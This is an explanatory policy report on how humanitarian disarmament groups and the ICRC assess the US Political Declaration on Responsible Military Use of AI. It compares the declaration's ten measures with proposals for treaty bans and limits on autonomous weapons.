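# How Humanitarian Disarmament Groups Judge the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

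## What the US declaration says and who has endorsed it

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page, non-binding statement of good practice for armed forces. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. US officials describe it as a way to make military AI safer while diplomats continue to debate weapons. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object that it prohibits nothing, that nobody can enforce it, and that it gives governments an easy alternative to binding rules. Much of the disagreement is about the wording, which changed between the two versions, and about which states have endorsed it.

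### The weapons, the forum and the campaigners

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. Most states taking part in UN talks on these weapons accept something close to this definition, but the talks failed in 2024 to settle even a working description, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions, for instance by listing possible targets, and leaves the final act to a person. The American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel, which both help intelligence staff designate targets, are examples. The difference between the two kinds of system can be small in practice,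 because an officer who approves a list of targets by reflex performs the final act without really deciding anything. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands the system, limits its use and actually makes the decision.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to the treaty's member states, has led this work since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates obligations for those who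 join, but that the consensus rule has for years produced modest outcomes instead. The United States is among the states that oppose a binding instrument.

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to arms control that focuses on the harm weapons do to people, especially civilians, and seeks treaties that ban or restrict the weapons causing it. Its supporters have previously pursued treaties elsewhere when negotiations in one forum were blocked. States concluded the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at standalone conferences, and drafted the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly.

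Stop Killer Robots (2024) describes itself as a coalition of over 250 organisations in more than 70 countries, committed to meaningful human control over the use of force. It campaigns for a treaty, as does Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses in war and elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of armed conflict, has proposed treaty rules of its own. Supporting a treaty does not mean that these groups dislike political declarations in general. Human Rights Watch (2025), for example, has published detailed guidance on carrying out the declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas.

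### From twelve points to ten measures

The State Department announced the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. Fifty-seven governments, including China's, agreed to the summit's own non-binding call to action. The US declaration was a separate document that drew on the ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in 2020 and on similar NATO principles. It came three weeks after the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

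No other state publicly endorsed it at the launch. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, calls this the first draft's main failing. The American Journal of International Law note identifies no announced endorser as of the end of October. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers in London on 1 November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November.

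The best-known change in the revision concerned nuclear weapons. The February text, whose twelve points appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The November text has nothing on the subject. Palayer and Bruun, following Depp, explain that some states read the point as legitimising nuclear weapons and would not endorse it. So the pledge was dropped because states without nuclear weapons objected, not because Washington wanted a freer hand. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States had already made the same pledge with Britain and France in a 2022 paper. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control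 official, repeated the pledge and invited China and Russia to make it too.

Several quieter changes matter more to the argument over autonomous weapons.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" to ensure that forces use AI only in line with their obligations | "Appropriate steps"; the word "only" is gone; a new sentence covers the protection of civilians |
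| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence applications | The word "all" is gone; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, with no auditor specified | Methods transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Shutting systems down | States build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Disengaging or deactivating is an example of a safeguard |
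| Exports | Discussions should take in exports of military AI | No mention |

Depp regards every change except the nuclear one as either an improvement or exceedingly minor. That is fair for automation bias and the sentence on civilians, but harder to accept for human judgment. The deleted phrase on human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09 and was the closest thing in the February text to a standard of human control over weapons. The point on deactivation also became looser, changing from a design requirement to an example of what a state might do. Depp also wrongly lists continued discussion among the things the drafters dropped, when they moved it to the commitments at the end.

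The definition of AI also changed slightly. The November version replaced "taking action", the last of the February version's examples of machine abilities, with "generating recommendations", which describes decision-support software better than it describes a weapon.

### The ten measures

The official text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has a short preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, and six commitments. Steene and Jenks's (2023) commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is the fullest guide to what the drafters meant. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration. Chris Jenks is a law-of-war adviser to the US Army's top lawyer.

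Under Measures A and B, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles, and should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep the use of AI consistent with international law. The most relevant law is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack. A legal review checks whether forces can lawfully use a given weapon or system. Steene and Jenks treat it as one of several options, alongside training and channels for reporting violations. Measure B also encourages states to consider how AI might protect civilians beyond what the law requires.

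Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", a term the declaration does not define. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use, which they say falls under measures B, E and G. Their model is Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding.

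Measure D covers only unintended bias. The commentary explains that an army might deliberately design a promotion-screening tool to favour air defence officers or linguists. Delegates at the first meeting of endorsers discussed the danger that biased data could lead a system to misidentify non-combatants on the battlefield.

The declaration also says that personnel should exercise appropriate care (measure E). Those who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking (measure G). Measure F calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that it gives no one outside a state's own defence establishment a right to inspect them.

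The remaining measures concern engineering practice. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use (H). In the 2024 briefing, Dean worried about militaries that buy an application and then use it for something it was never designed to do. Testing should continue across a system's whole life (I), and if a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Measure J covers safeguards against failure, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such a safeguard need not involve a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of automated self-destruct equipment on space rockets, which reacts faster than a human monitor could.

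"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, and each state decides for itself what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility for testing and safeguards, arguing that precautions should increase with the harm a failure could do. That is sensible engineering, but the flexibility also means that two endorsers could follow the same measure in very different ways without breaching it.

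The declaration switches from "should" to "will" in its closing commitments. Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" on how they are carrying it out. They will also support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use, continue discussions with each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world. The declaration sets no deadline for releasing the information, names no body to receive it and has no procedure for dealing with a state that releases none.

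Steene and Jenks state that the declaration neither adds to nor changes the legal obligations of endorsing states. The word "must" appears only in the preamble, where it restates duties that already bind states.

The declaration covers far more than weapons. Its term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems, intelligence software, and systems for recruitment, accounting and payroll. Dean called the measures "meta rules", meant for any application in any setting. Only measures C and E name weapon systems, as examples of a broader category, and the term "autonomous weapon system" never appears. This breadth is an advantage for people worried about software that generates target lists, because the Geneva talks concern weapons and largely leave such software aside. But it is a difficulty for those who want particular weapons banned, since the text has no category of unacceptable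 system, only better and worse ways of handling whatever a military chooses to build.

Finally, the endorsing states promise to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", in practice mainly the CCW. In *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), written two weeks after the launch, officials described the declaration as "complementary to, but independent of" the CCW talks in Geneva. They added that it was not the right time to start negotiating a treaty, since states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The clause leaves endorsing states free to seek a treaty or to resist one, as the United States was doing.

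### Endorsers, absentees and the first plenary

Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 46 on 13 November, including the United States. There were 51 by January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and 54 by late March. Palayer and Bruun count 58 at the end of December 2024.

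More than half of the early endorsers are European, but the list also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Morocco, Malawi, Liberia and Libya. Austria endorsed the declaration too, although in 2018 it had proposed, with Brazil and Chile, that the CCW open negotiations on a binding instrument. It evidently saw no contradiction between the two, and in 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

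The list of endorsers has large gaps. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) noted that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India were absent, along with most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Depp added Pakistan, the Philippines and Norway, whose absence is surprising because it is a NATO member. Israel was also missing then but has since joined, as it confirmed in a submission to the UN. Analysts Wang consulted for *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Depp supports the declaration but concedes that these absences weaken it, because an agreement among states that already agree merely writes down an existing norm.

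The endorsers held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), the account of the university centre that co-hosted it, counts 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Forty-six of those countries were endorsers and 14 were observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They divided most of the measures among three working groups:

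- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took training, auditable documentation and appropriate care.
- Oversight, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

Much of the plenary's agenda came from the Pentagon, whose staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against its ethical principles. The Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine described their own policies. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the plenary, saw particular value in letting governments discuss their difficulties with one another. "This is not just a piece of paper," Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, told Breaking Defense afterwards, and the delegates planned to reconvene in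 2025. The declaration's meetings are closed, while the REAIM summits admit activists and other non-governmental groups. US enthusiasm for such texts did not last. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the US declined to sign the outcome document of the third REAIM summit in February 2026.

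## What Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and allied groups object to

Campaigners reacted to the declaration on the day of its launch. Ousman Noor, the government relations manager of Stop Killer Robots, called it "toxic" and urged states to avoid it entirely, Gizmodo (2023) reported. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder. Critics raised largely the same objections: the declaration bans no weapon, is weaker than what the United States had already proposed in Geneva, and cannot be enforced. Human Rights Watch has since also objected to the language of "responsible" AI. Most of this criticism dates from February and March 2023, so it concerns the first version, and some of it applies less well to the November revision.

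### No prohibitions and no limits

In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), Stop Killer Robots ranked the commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN talks. The campaign wanted bans on systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control and on systems that target people. It also wanted limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and at what scale. Neither the February 2023 declaration nor the November version contains any of these measures.

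One possible defence is that the declaration does not need to list illegal weapons, because humanitarian law already prohibits some, including any that are inherently indiscriminate. Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration does not change existing obligations. The campaign therefore went too far when it wrote that the declaration "permits" autonomous weapons, since a non-binding text cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful.

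But this defence does not meet the campaign's demands. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants and does not expressly require a person to choose each one. A ban on systems that target people would be new law, as would a fixed limit on how long or over what area a system may operate, so a promise to obey existing rules provides neither. The closest measure to such a limit is measure H, which calls for explicit and well-defined uses. An army could satisfy it by defining a drone's use as attacking armoured vehicles, without limiting where or how long the drone may search.

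The campaign also argued, less convincingly, that the declaration neglects predictability, understandability, explainability, reliability and traceability. The February text, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced it, already covered traceability through provisions for auditable methods and data sources, understandability through training in a system's limitations, and reliability through rigorous testing throughout the system's life. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* notes that traceability and reliability are also among the five Pentagon principles behind the declaration.

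The revised version keeps all of this in measures F, G and I, but the measures cover less than the campaign's terms do. Measure F concerns how developers build a system. Investigators would need a record of a system's use to work out why it struck a particular house, and no measure provides for one. Under measure G, users should understand in general what a system can and cannot do, but that does not mean they could find out why it produced a given result. Testing under measure I should show how predictable a system is, but the declaration does not say that a military must keep an unpredictable system out of service.

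Existing law does not clearly fill these gaps. In March 2023 the Palestinian delegation told the Geneva talks that conditions such as predictability, explainability and traceability appear nowhere in humanitarian law, because its drafters did not have to deal with autonomous machines. Acheson (2023) reports this in *Taking on the War-Builders*, written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

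The November revision strengthened the critics' case on human control. Two days before the declaration's launch, Human Rights Watch (2023) had criticised the Pentagon for leaving ambiguities in Directive 3000.09, including its provision on "appropriate levels of human judgment". The revision deleted that phrase from the declaration, leaving no standard of human judgment there, although critics had asked for a clearer one.

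### The joint proposal in Geneva

Stop Killer Robots also called the declaration a significant step backwards from the US position at the UN. Varella (2023) made the same point for Reaching Critical Will in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, noting that the declaration does not recognise that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited.

They had in mind the position that Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set out in a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) includes a section on weapons that states must not use in any circumstances: those that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those that are inherently indiscriminate, and those that nobody could use lawfully for some other reason. The six governments took this wording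 from the final declaration of the CCW's previous review conference, and the same rule applies to every weapon, autonomous or not.

Other clauses bar developers from designing a system to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would "invariably" be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. These clauses go slightly further than the rules on use because they restrict what engineers can build, but they are still narrow. A weapon that caused excessive civilian harm in most attacks, but not all, would not violate the "invariably" clause.

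| What the campaign wants | Joint proposal, 2022 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that people cannot meaningfully control | Only on systems that nobody could use lawfully | None |
| Ban on systems that target people | None, apart from systems designed to attack civilians | None |
| Limits on time, area and scale | Optional measures to reduce risk | None |
| Predictable effects | Developers must make effects possible to anticipate and control, as the law requires | Rigorous testing within defined uses |
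| Tracing what happened in an attack | Reporting and investigating incidents, as good practice | Auditable development records |

The same governments revised the paper in March 2023, a few weeks after the campaign's statement. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) has "prohibitions" in its subtitle and reads more like a treaty, but under Article 7 the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, written for the disarmament group Article 36, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) found that the draft added little clarity about which weapons would be prohibited beyond what the law already forbids. The US government does not really dispute this. In a later submission to the UN, it said that humanitarian law already provides the prohibitions and that states should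 spell out how they apply.

So the joint proposal created no new prohibition, and the charge of retreat is only partly right. But the declaration's wording is weaker than that of the joint proposal, which acknowledged that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable and mentioned limits on duration and area as an option. The tone had also changed since October 2022, when the United States joined some 70 states in recognising serious humanitarian, legal and ethical risks from these weapons. The risks the declaration's preamble mentions are unintended bias and accidents.

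The US did not, however, change its policy position in Geneva. Officials told Breaking Defense that they would keep promoting the joint proposal, and that the declaration differed because it covered military AI in general. According to Varella, four days after the launch the US delegation suggested that the expert group organise its discussions around four themes, including prohibitions. Varella found it surprising that the delegates did not mention the declaration.

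*Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) instead reported that the March paper "draws heavily" on the declaration. The dates make that unlikely, because the paper's 2022 version already covered testing, training, unintended bias and a responsible chain of command. It also covered automation bias, which the declaration did not mention until November 2023. Both texts probably drew on existing Pentagon policy.

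### Enforcement, and the treaties on mines and cluster munitions

Mary Wareham, arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, responded to the launch by saying this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations", Gizmodo reported. She wanted the United States to help negotiate new law instead. In March, she told delegates in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as if they are doing something. She also feared that the US and Dutch texts could lead to even greater investment in autonomous weapons. She gave no evidence for this prediction, and militaries had plenty of other reasons to invest.

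The Arms Control Association raised a narrower objection. Its senior fellow Michael Klare called the US principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable, because a state could endorse them, claim to follow them and then violate them "with impunity". The declaration has no reporting deadline or compliance procedure, which supports his point. Stop Killer Robots (2026) similarly considered the REAIM summits' "unenforceable guidelines" no substitute for law.

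The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, the precedents these groups cite most often, also have no court and no automatic sanctions, but they set specific obligations with deadlines. Members of the landmine treaty must destroy their stockpiles within four years, clear mined land within ten unless they obtain an extension, and report every year. Outsiders can check much of this, and a newly laid mine is physical evidence of a breach. It would be far harder to show that an officer had failed to exercise "appropriate care". Much of the weakness Klare identified therefore comes from the declaration's vague wording as well as its lack of legal force, and a treaty that relied on the word "appropriate" as often would also be hard to enforce.

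Campaigners also trust treaties because a ban can stigmatise a weapon, and the stigma can influence states that never joined. Some evidence supports this. The United States has never joined the landmine treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for about thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, decided in 2016 to stop making them.

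Negotiating outside the CCW also appeals to these groups because it could be faster. Wareham told the Geneva delegates that like-minded countries had negotiated strong treaties outside the CCW in 15 months or less. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the lack of progress inside the CCW on consensus decisions, the absence of deadlines, threats to inclusivity and the lack of a common purpose. The groups disagree about whether to leave the CCW. Wareham said it was time to go, but Moyes and Sohrabi thought its discussions had been valuable for working out what a treaty should contain, and they wanted to develop that work elsewhere without walking out.

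Sceptics can reply that the states that matter most, including China, India, Russia and the United States, have joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions. All four have the means to build autonomous weapons. The US government also sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024, during a major war, despite the stigma attached to both weapons.

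More recently, some member states have left disarmament treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Later that year, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

These departures are a serious problem for the argument from stigma. The five governments left because a hostile neighbour outside the treaty had kept the weapon, and a government facing a rival's autonomous drones might well reason the same way. But about 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, and leaving it took parliamentary votes, a formal notice and a six-month wait, with ministers having to defend the decision in public. A state that loses interest in the Political Declaration can stop following it, and other governments may never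 find out.

The precedents suggest that a binding ban makes it harder for a state to reverse its position, and more visible when it does, but that some members may still leave when a threat is close. A ban might also work less well for autonomous weapons than for mines, which are easy to recognise, because the same drone could attack targets picked by an operator one day and by its software the next.

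### The language of responsibility

The most recent criticism comes from Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for a UN meeting in Geneva that June. The meeting was the first on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), and the United States did not attend. Human Rights Watch credits the Political Declaration, the REAIM documents and a 2025 Paris declaration on human control with raising awareness, but objects that they go no further than "responsibility", an imprecise term that risks "erasing" duties states already have and "obscuring" where new rules are needed. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, raised a similar concern in 2023 about the first REAIM summit's call to action, telling Courthouse News that its extra language further obscured the way to a binding instrument.

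The declaration gives little support to the charge that it erases existing duties. Its preamble states that military AI must comply with international law, and measure B repeats the point. Steene and Jenks add that "appropriate care" in war naturally includes obeying the law of armed conflict.

The charge of obscuring the need for new rules is more convincing. The American Journal of International Law note observes that the voluntary form of the "responsible AI" approach implies that existing law is adequate, and that its aim is to facilitate military AI rather than prohibit it. Steene and Jenks's own commentary also supports the charge. To explain appropriate care, they quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which staff should reduce risks while still allowing AI development "at the pace the Department needs". On that reading, the Pentagon's wish for speed helps determine how much care is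 appropriate.

Speed is one of the briefing's main concerns. Humanitarian law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the military situation. Human Rights Watch argues that an army must not create its own time pressure by choosing a fast AI system and then use that pressure as an excuse for checking less. It cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its developers said cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. It also cites +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed tens of thousands of people as targets in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the person was male.

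This criticism is harder for the declaration's supporters to dismiss than the complaint about missing weapon bans, because Lavender is decision-support software, which the declaration is meant to cover. The declaration's remedy for automation bias is training, but training will not much help an officer who has 20 seconds and no means of checking the output. None of the ten measures deals with the pace of targeting. Human Rights Watch also argues that tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems behave, and that armed forces are deploying systems before testing them adequately.

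Human Rights Watch therefore joins Stop Killer Robots in calling for a moratorium under which armed forces would immediately stop basing their choice of targets on AI of any kind, including generative models. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that people can keep up with the speed and scale of the systems they operate and that no life-and-death decision is automated in practice. It would not cover autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty. The proposal leaves open what counts as the "basis" of a decision, so it is unclear whether an analyst could still use software to rank possible targets and then check each one against other intelligence.

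The same briefing recommends that states develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews and auditing. The declaration's working groups had worked on much the same subjects in 2024. Human Rights Watch evidently accepts such practices but objects to relying on them while armies keep using the software to choose targets.

Other groups go further. In *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, the digital rights group Access Now joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in calling on governments and technology companies to halt the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In 2023, Amnesty's Agnès Callamard used the REAIM summit to call for binding rules on autonomous weapons, and a week later she warned that such weapons risked "automating killing".

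Acheson rejects the premise of the responsible-AI approach. In Acheson's view, legal reviews, field tests and operator training will make no difference, because weapons exist to kill and processing data faster only helps armies kill more people. Acheson therefore has little reason to care whether measure G or measure I could be better drafted, unlike the Arms Control Association, which praised the principles and regretted that they were voluntary.

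## The treaty rules the International Committee of the Red Cross wants

The ICRC also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its proposal overlaps heavily with the one from Stop Killer Robots. Unlike Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC is not a campaign, and it took longer to decide that new law was necessary.

### The ICRC's mandate and its change of position

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the organization's mandate comes from states. The ICRC's neutrality helps it work on both sides of a front line, where staff need the consent of whoever controls the territory to visit prisoners and deliver aid. It would risk losing that access if it called a government's policy "toxic", as a campaigner can, and it usually raises complaints about particular governments in private.

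The ICRC does take positions on weapons, and it has long helped prepare new humanitarian law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably follow the ICRC's lead on this subject.

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practices. In May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules (ICRC 2021). It argued that existing law did not resolve all the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions, and that without new rules military practice might erode the protections people already have.

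The same paper mentions a political declaration among the measures that could complement a treaty, but it appeared 21 months before the US launched its declaration, so the remark neither praises nor criticizes the American text. No known ICRC comment addresses the US declaration. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), a statement to the Geneva talks about three weeks after the launch, welcomes growing attention to the issue and names the REAIM summit, but not the declaration that the US had announced there. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), from May, also names only the summit. Neutrality may partly explain the silence, although the ICRC was quite blunt in that May statement about a text that CCW members, including the United States, had just agreed. The ICRC's call for a treaty predates the declaration and is not a judgment of it.

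### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC, much as most states do, defines an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors trigger a strike when something matches a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The weapon need not contain AI. Mines count as crude autonomous weapons, and so do ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A missile that homes in on a target a person has already picked does not count.

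The ICRC asks states to agree on three things:

1. A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.
3. Limits on all the others, covering the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the situations in which forces may use them, and human supervision.

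The third part has changed since 2021. The original paper gave two of the limits only as examples: attacking only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, and operating only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) makes both mandatory. It is more flexible on supervision, requiring that a person be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

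Commanders who use an autonomous weapon have to make their legal judgments about targets and civilian harm when they activate it, covering every strike it might carry out anywhere in its area until it stops. The ICRC bases much of its reasoning on this problem, arguing that nobody can make such judgments unless strict limits have already narrowed the possible outcomes.

The first ban is the closest to existing law because it builds on the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon without knowing what will trigger it is like firing blind. It is hard to decide which weapons the ban should cover. The 2025 paper describes weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, while in May 2023 the ICRC proposed banning weapons that learn new targets during use and "perhaps" all those controlled by machine learning. A fixed image classifier that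 engineers have tested thousands of times is much more predictable than one that keeps changing in flight, even if nobody can fully explain either. Scharre expected states to argue about what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC's own papers have not settled the question, and the ban's "sufficiently" is about as vague as the declaration's "appropriate".

The second ban is much clearer. Soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack, and a soldier can gain or lose that protection within seconds. No signal for surrender is universally agreed. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in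 hostilities, and that can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell them.

The ICRC concludes from this that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. This is slightly weaker than saying that existing law already forbids them all. The ICRC also objects to "death by algorithm" on ethical grounds, because nobody deliberates about the particular person who dies, and because a human may hold back even when killing would be lawful.

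The same concern about change is behind the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while an army is using it, and it may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a weapon reaches it.

The ICRC says most of these limits match what armed forces already do, and it wants states to write them into law before practice changes. Its preferred precedents are the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had used the weapons in battle. The ICRC admits that mines have been harder to eliminate because military powers will not give them up before their potential adversaries do.

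These rules would not apply to decision-support software such as Lavender. The ICRC has separate preliminary recommendations for such software, and several of them resemble the declaration's measures on testing, legal review and training. The ICRC goes further than the declaration by recommending that users be able to challenge a system's output, that armies rule out some uses altogether, and that no software feed targets directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

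### One loitering munition, two targets

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an army sends one to search an area for an hour and strike anyone its sensors classify as a fighter. Now suppose the army sends the same munition to look for a military radar instead.

| | Anyone classified as a fighter | A military radar |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | No ban; calls for steps such as legal review, senior oversight, training, testing and safeguards | The same |
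| ICRC | Forbidden | Allowed if predictable, away from civilians, limited in time, area and number of strikes, and supervised or able to neutralise itself |
| Stop Killer Robots | Forbidden | Allowed only with meaningful human control and limits on time, area and scale |

The declaration would leave the first mission to the army's judgment. Testing might show how often the classifier mistakes a farmer with a spade for a rifleman, but the declaration sets no error rate above which the army could not use the munition. Humanitarian law would still apply, but the commander and the government's lawyers would decide whether the mission was lawful. It could be unlawful if, for example, the commander knew that enemy soldiers in the area were surrendering and that the munition could not recognise surrender.

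The ICRC's rules forbid the mission even if the search lasts five minutes, the area is an empty desert and the classifier is almost always right. If an operator instead watched the video, picked out a particular person and directed the munition at that person, the munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, and ordinary humanitarian law would govern the attack. Stop Killer Robots would still require meaningful human control.

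Changing the target to a radar makes a large difference to the ICRC, which counts military radars as military objectives by nature, but none under the declaration, whose measures do not depend on what an army attacks. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC discusses loitering weapons sent against radars as part of an attack on an air-defence network, and accepts that a commander may consider the whole operation when weighing the military value of each strike. Even if a strike killed the radar's crew, the munition would not fall under the second ban, which concerns weapons that target people directly. The ICRC still has ethical concerns about any autonomous weapon that endangers people.

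The ICRC's remaining limits would still bar the munition from attacking an enemy mobile radar parked beside a block of flats, even though existing law might allow a pilot to bomb it there. If jamming cut the link to the operator, the munition would have to be able to neutralise itself once it no longer served its purpose.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules argue that a treaty would be redundant where it repeats existing law and could do harm where it goes further. The ICRC agrees with them that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and already prohibits the worst of them, and it thinks a rigorous legal review should lead to many of the limits it proposes. In 2021 the US government was pushing for compliance with existing laws of war, Defense One reported, and it later took the same view at the UN.

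The ICRC replies that states do not agree on what existing law requires. Lawyers dispute even basic questions, such as whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it or when it selects a target, and whether several strikes are one attack or many. The answers determine when commanders have to assess the risk to civilians, and how much they must be able to foresee at that point. In May 2023, the CCW's expert group agreed that forces must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law. The ICRC objected that this "adds nothing", because the group had not identified which weapons those were. The ICRC's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law is already clear, but it does not show that the rules the ICRC proposes are the right ones.

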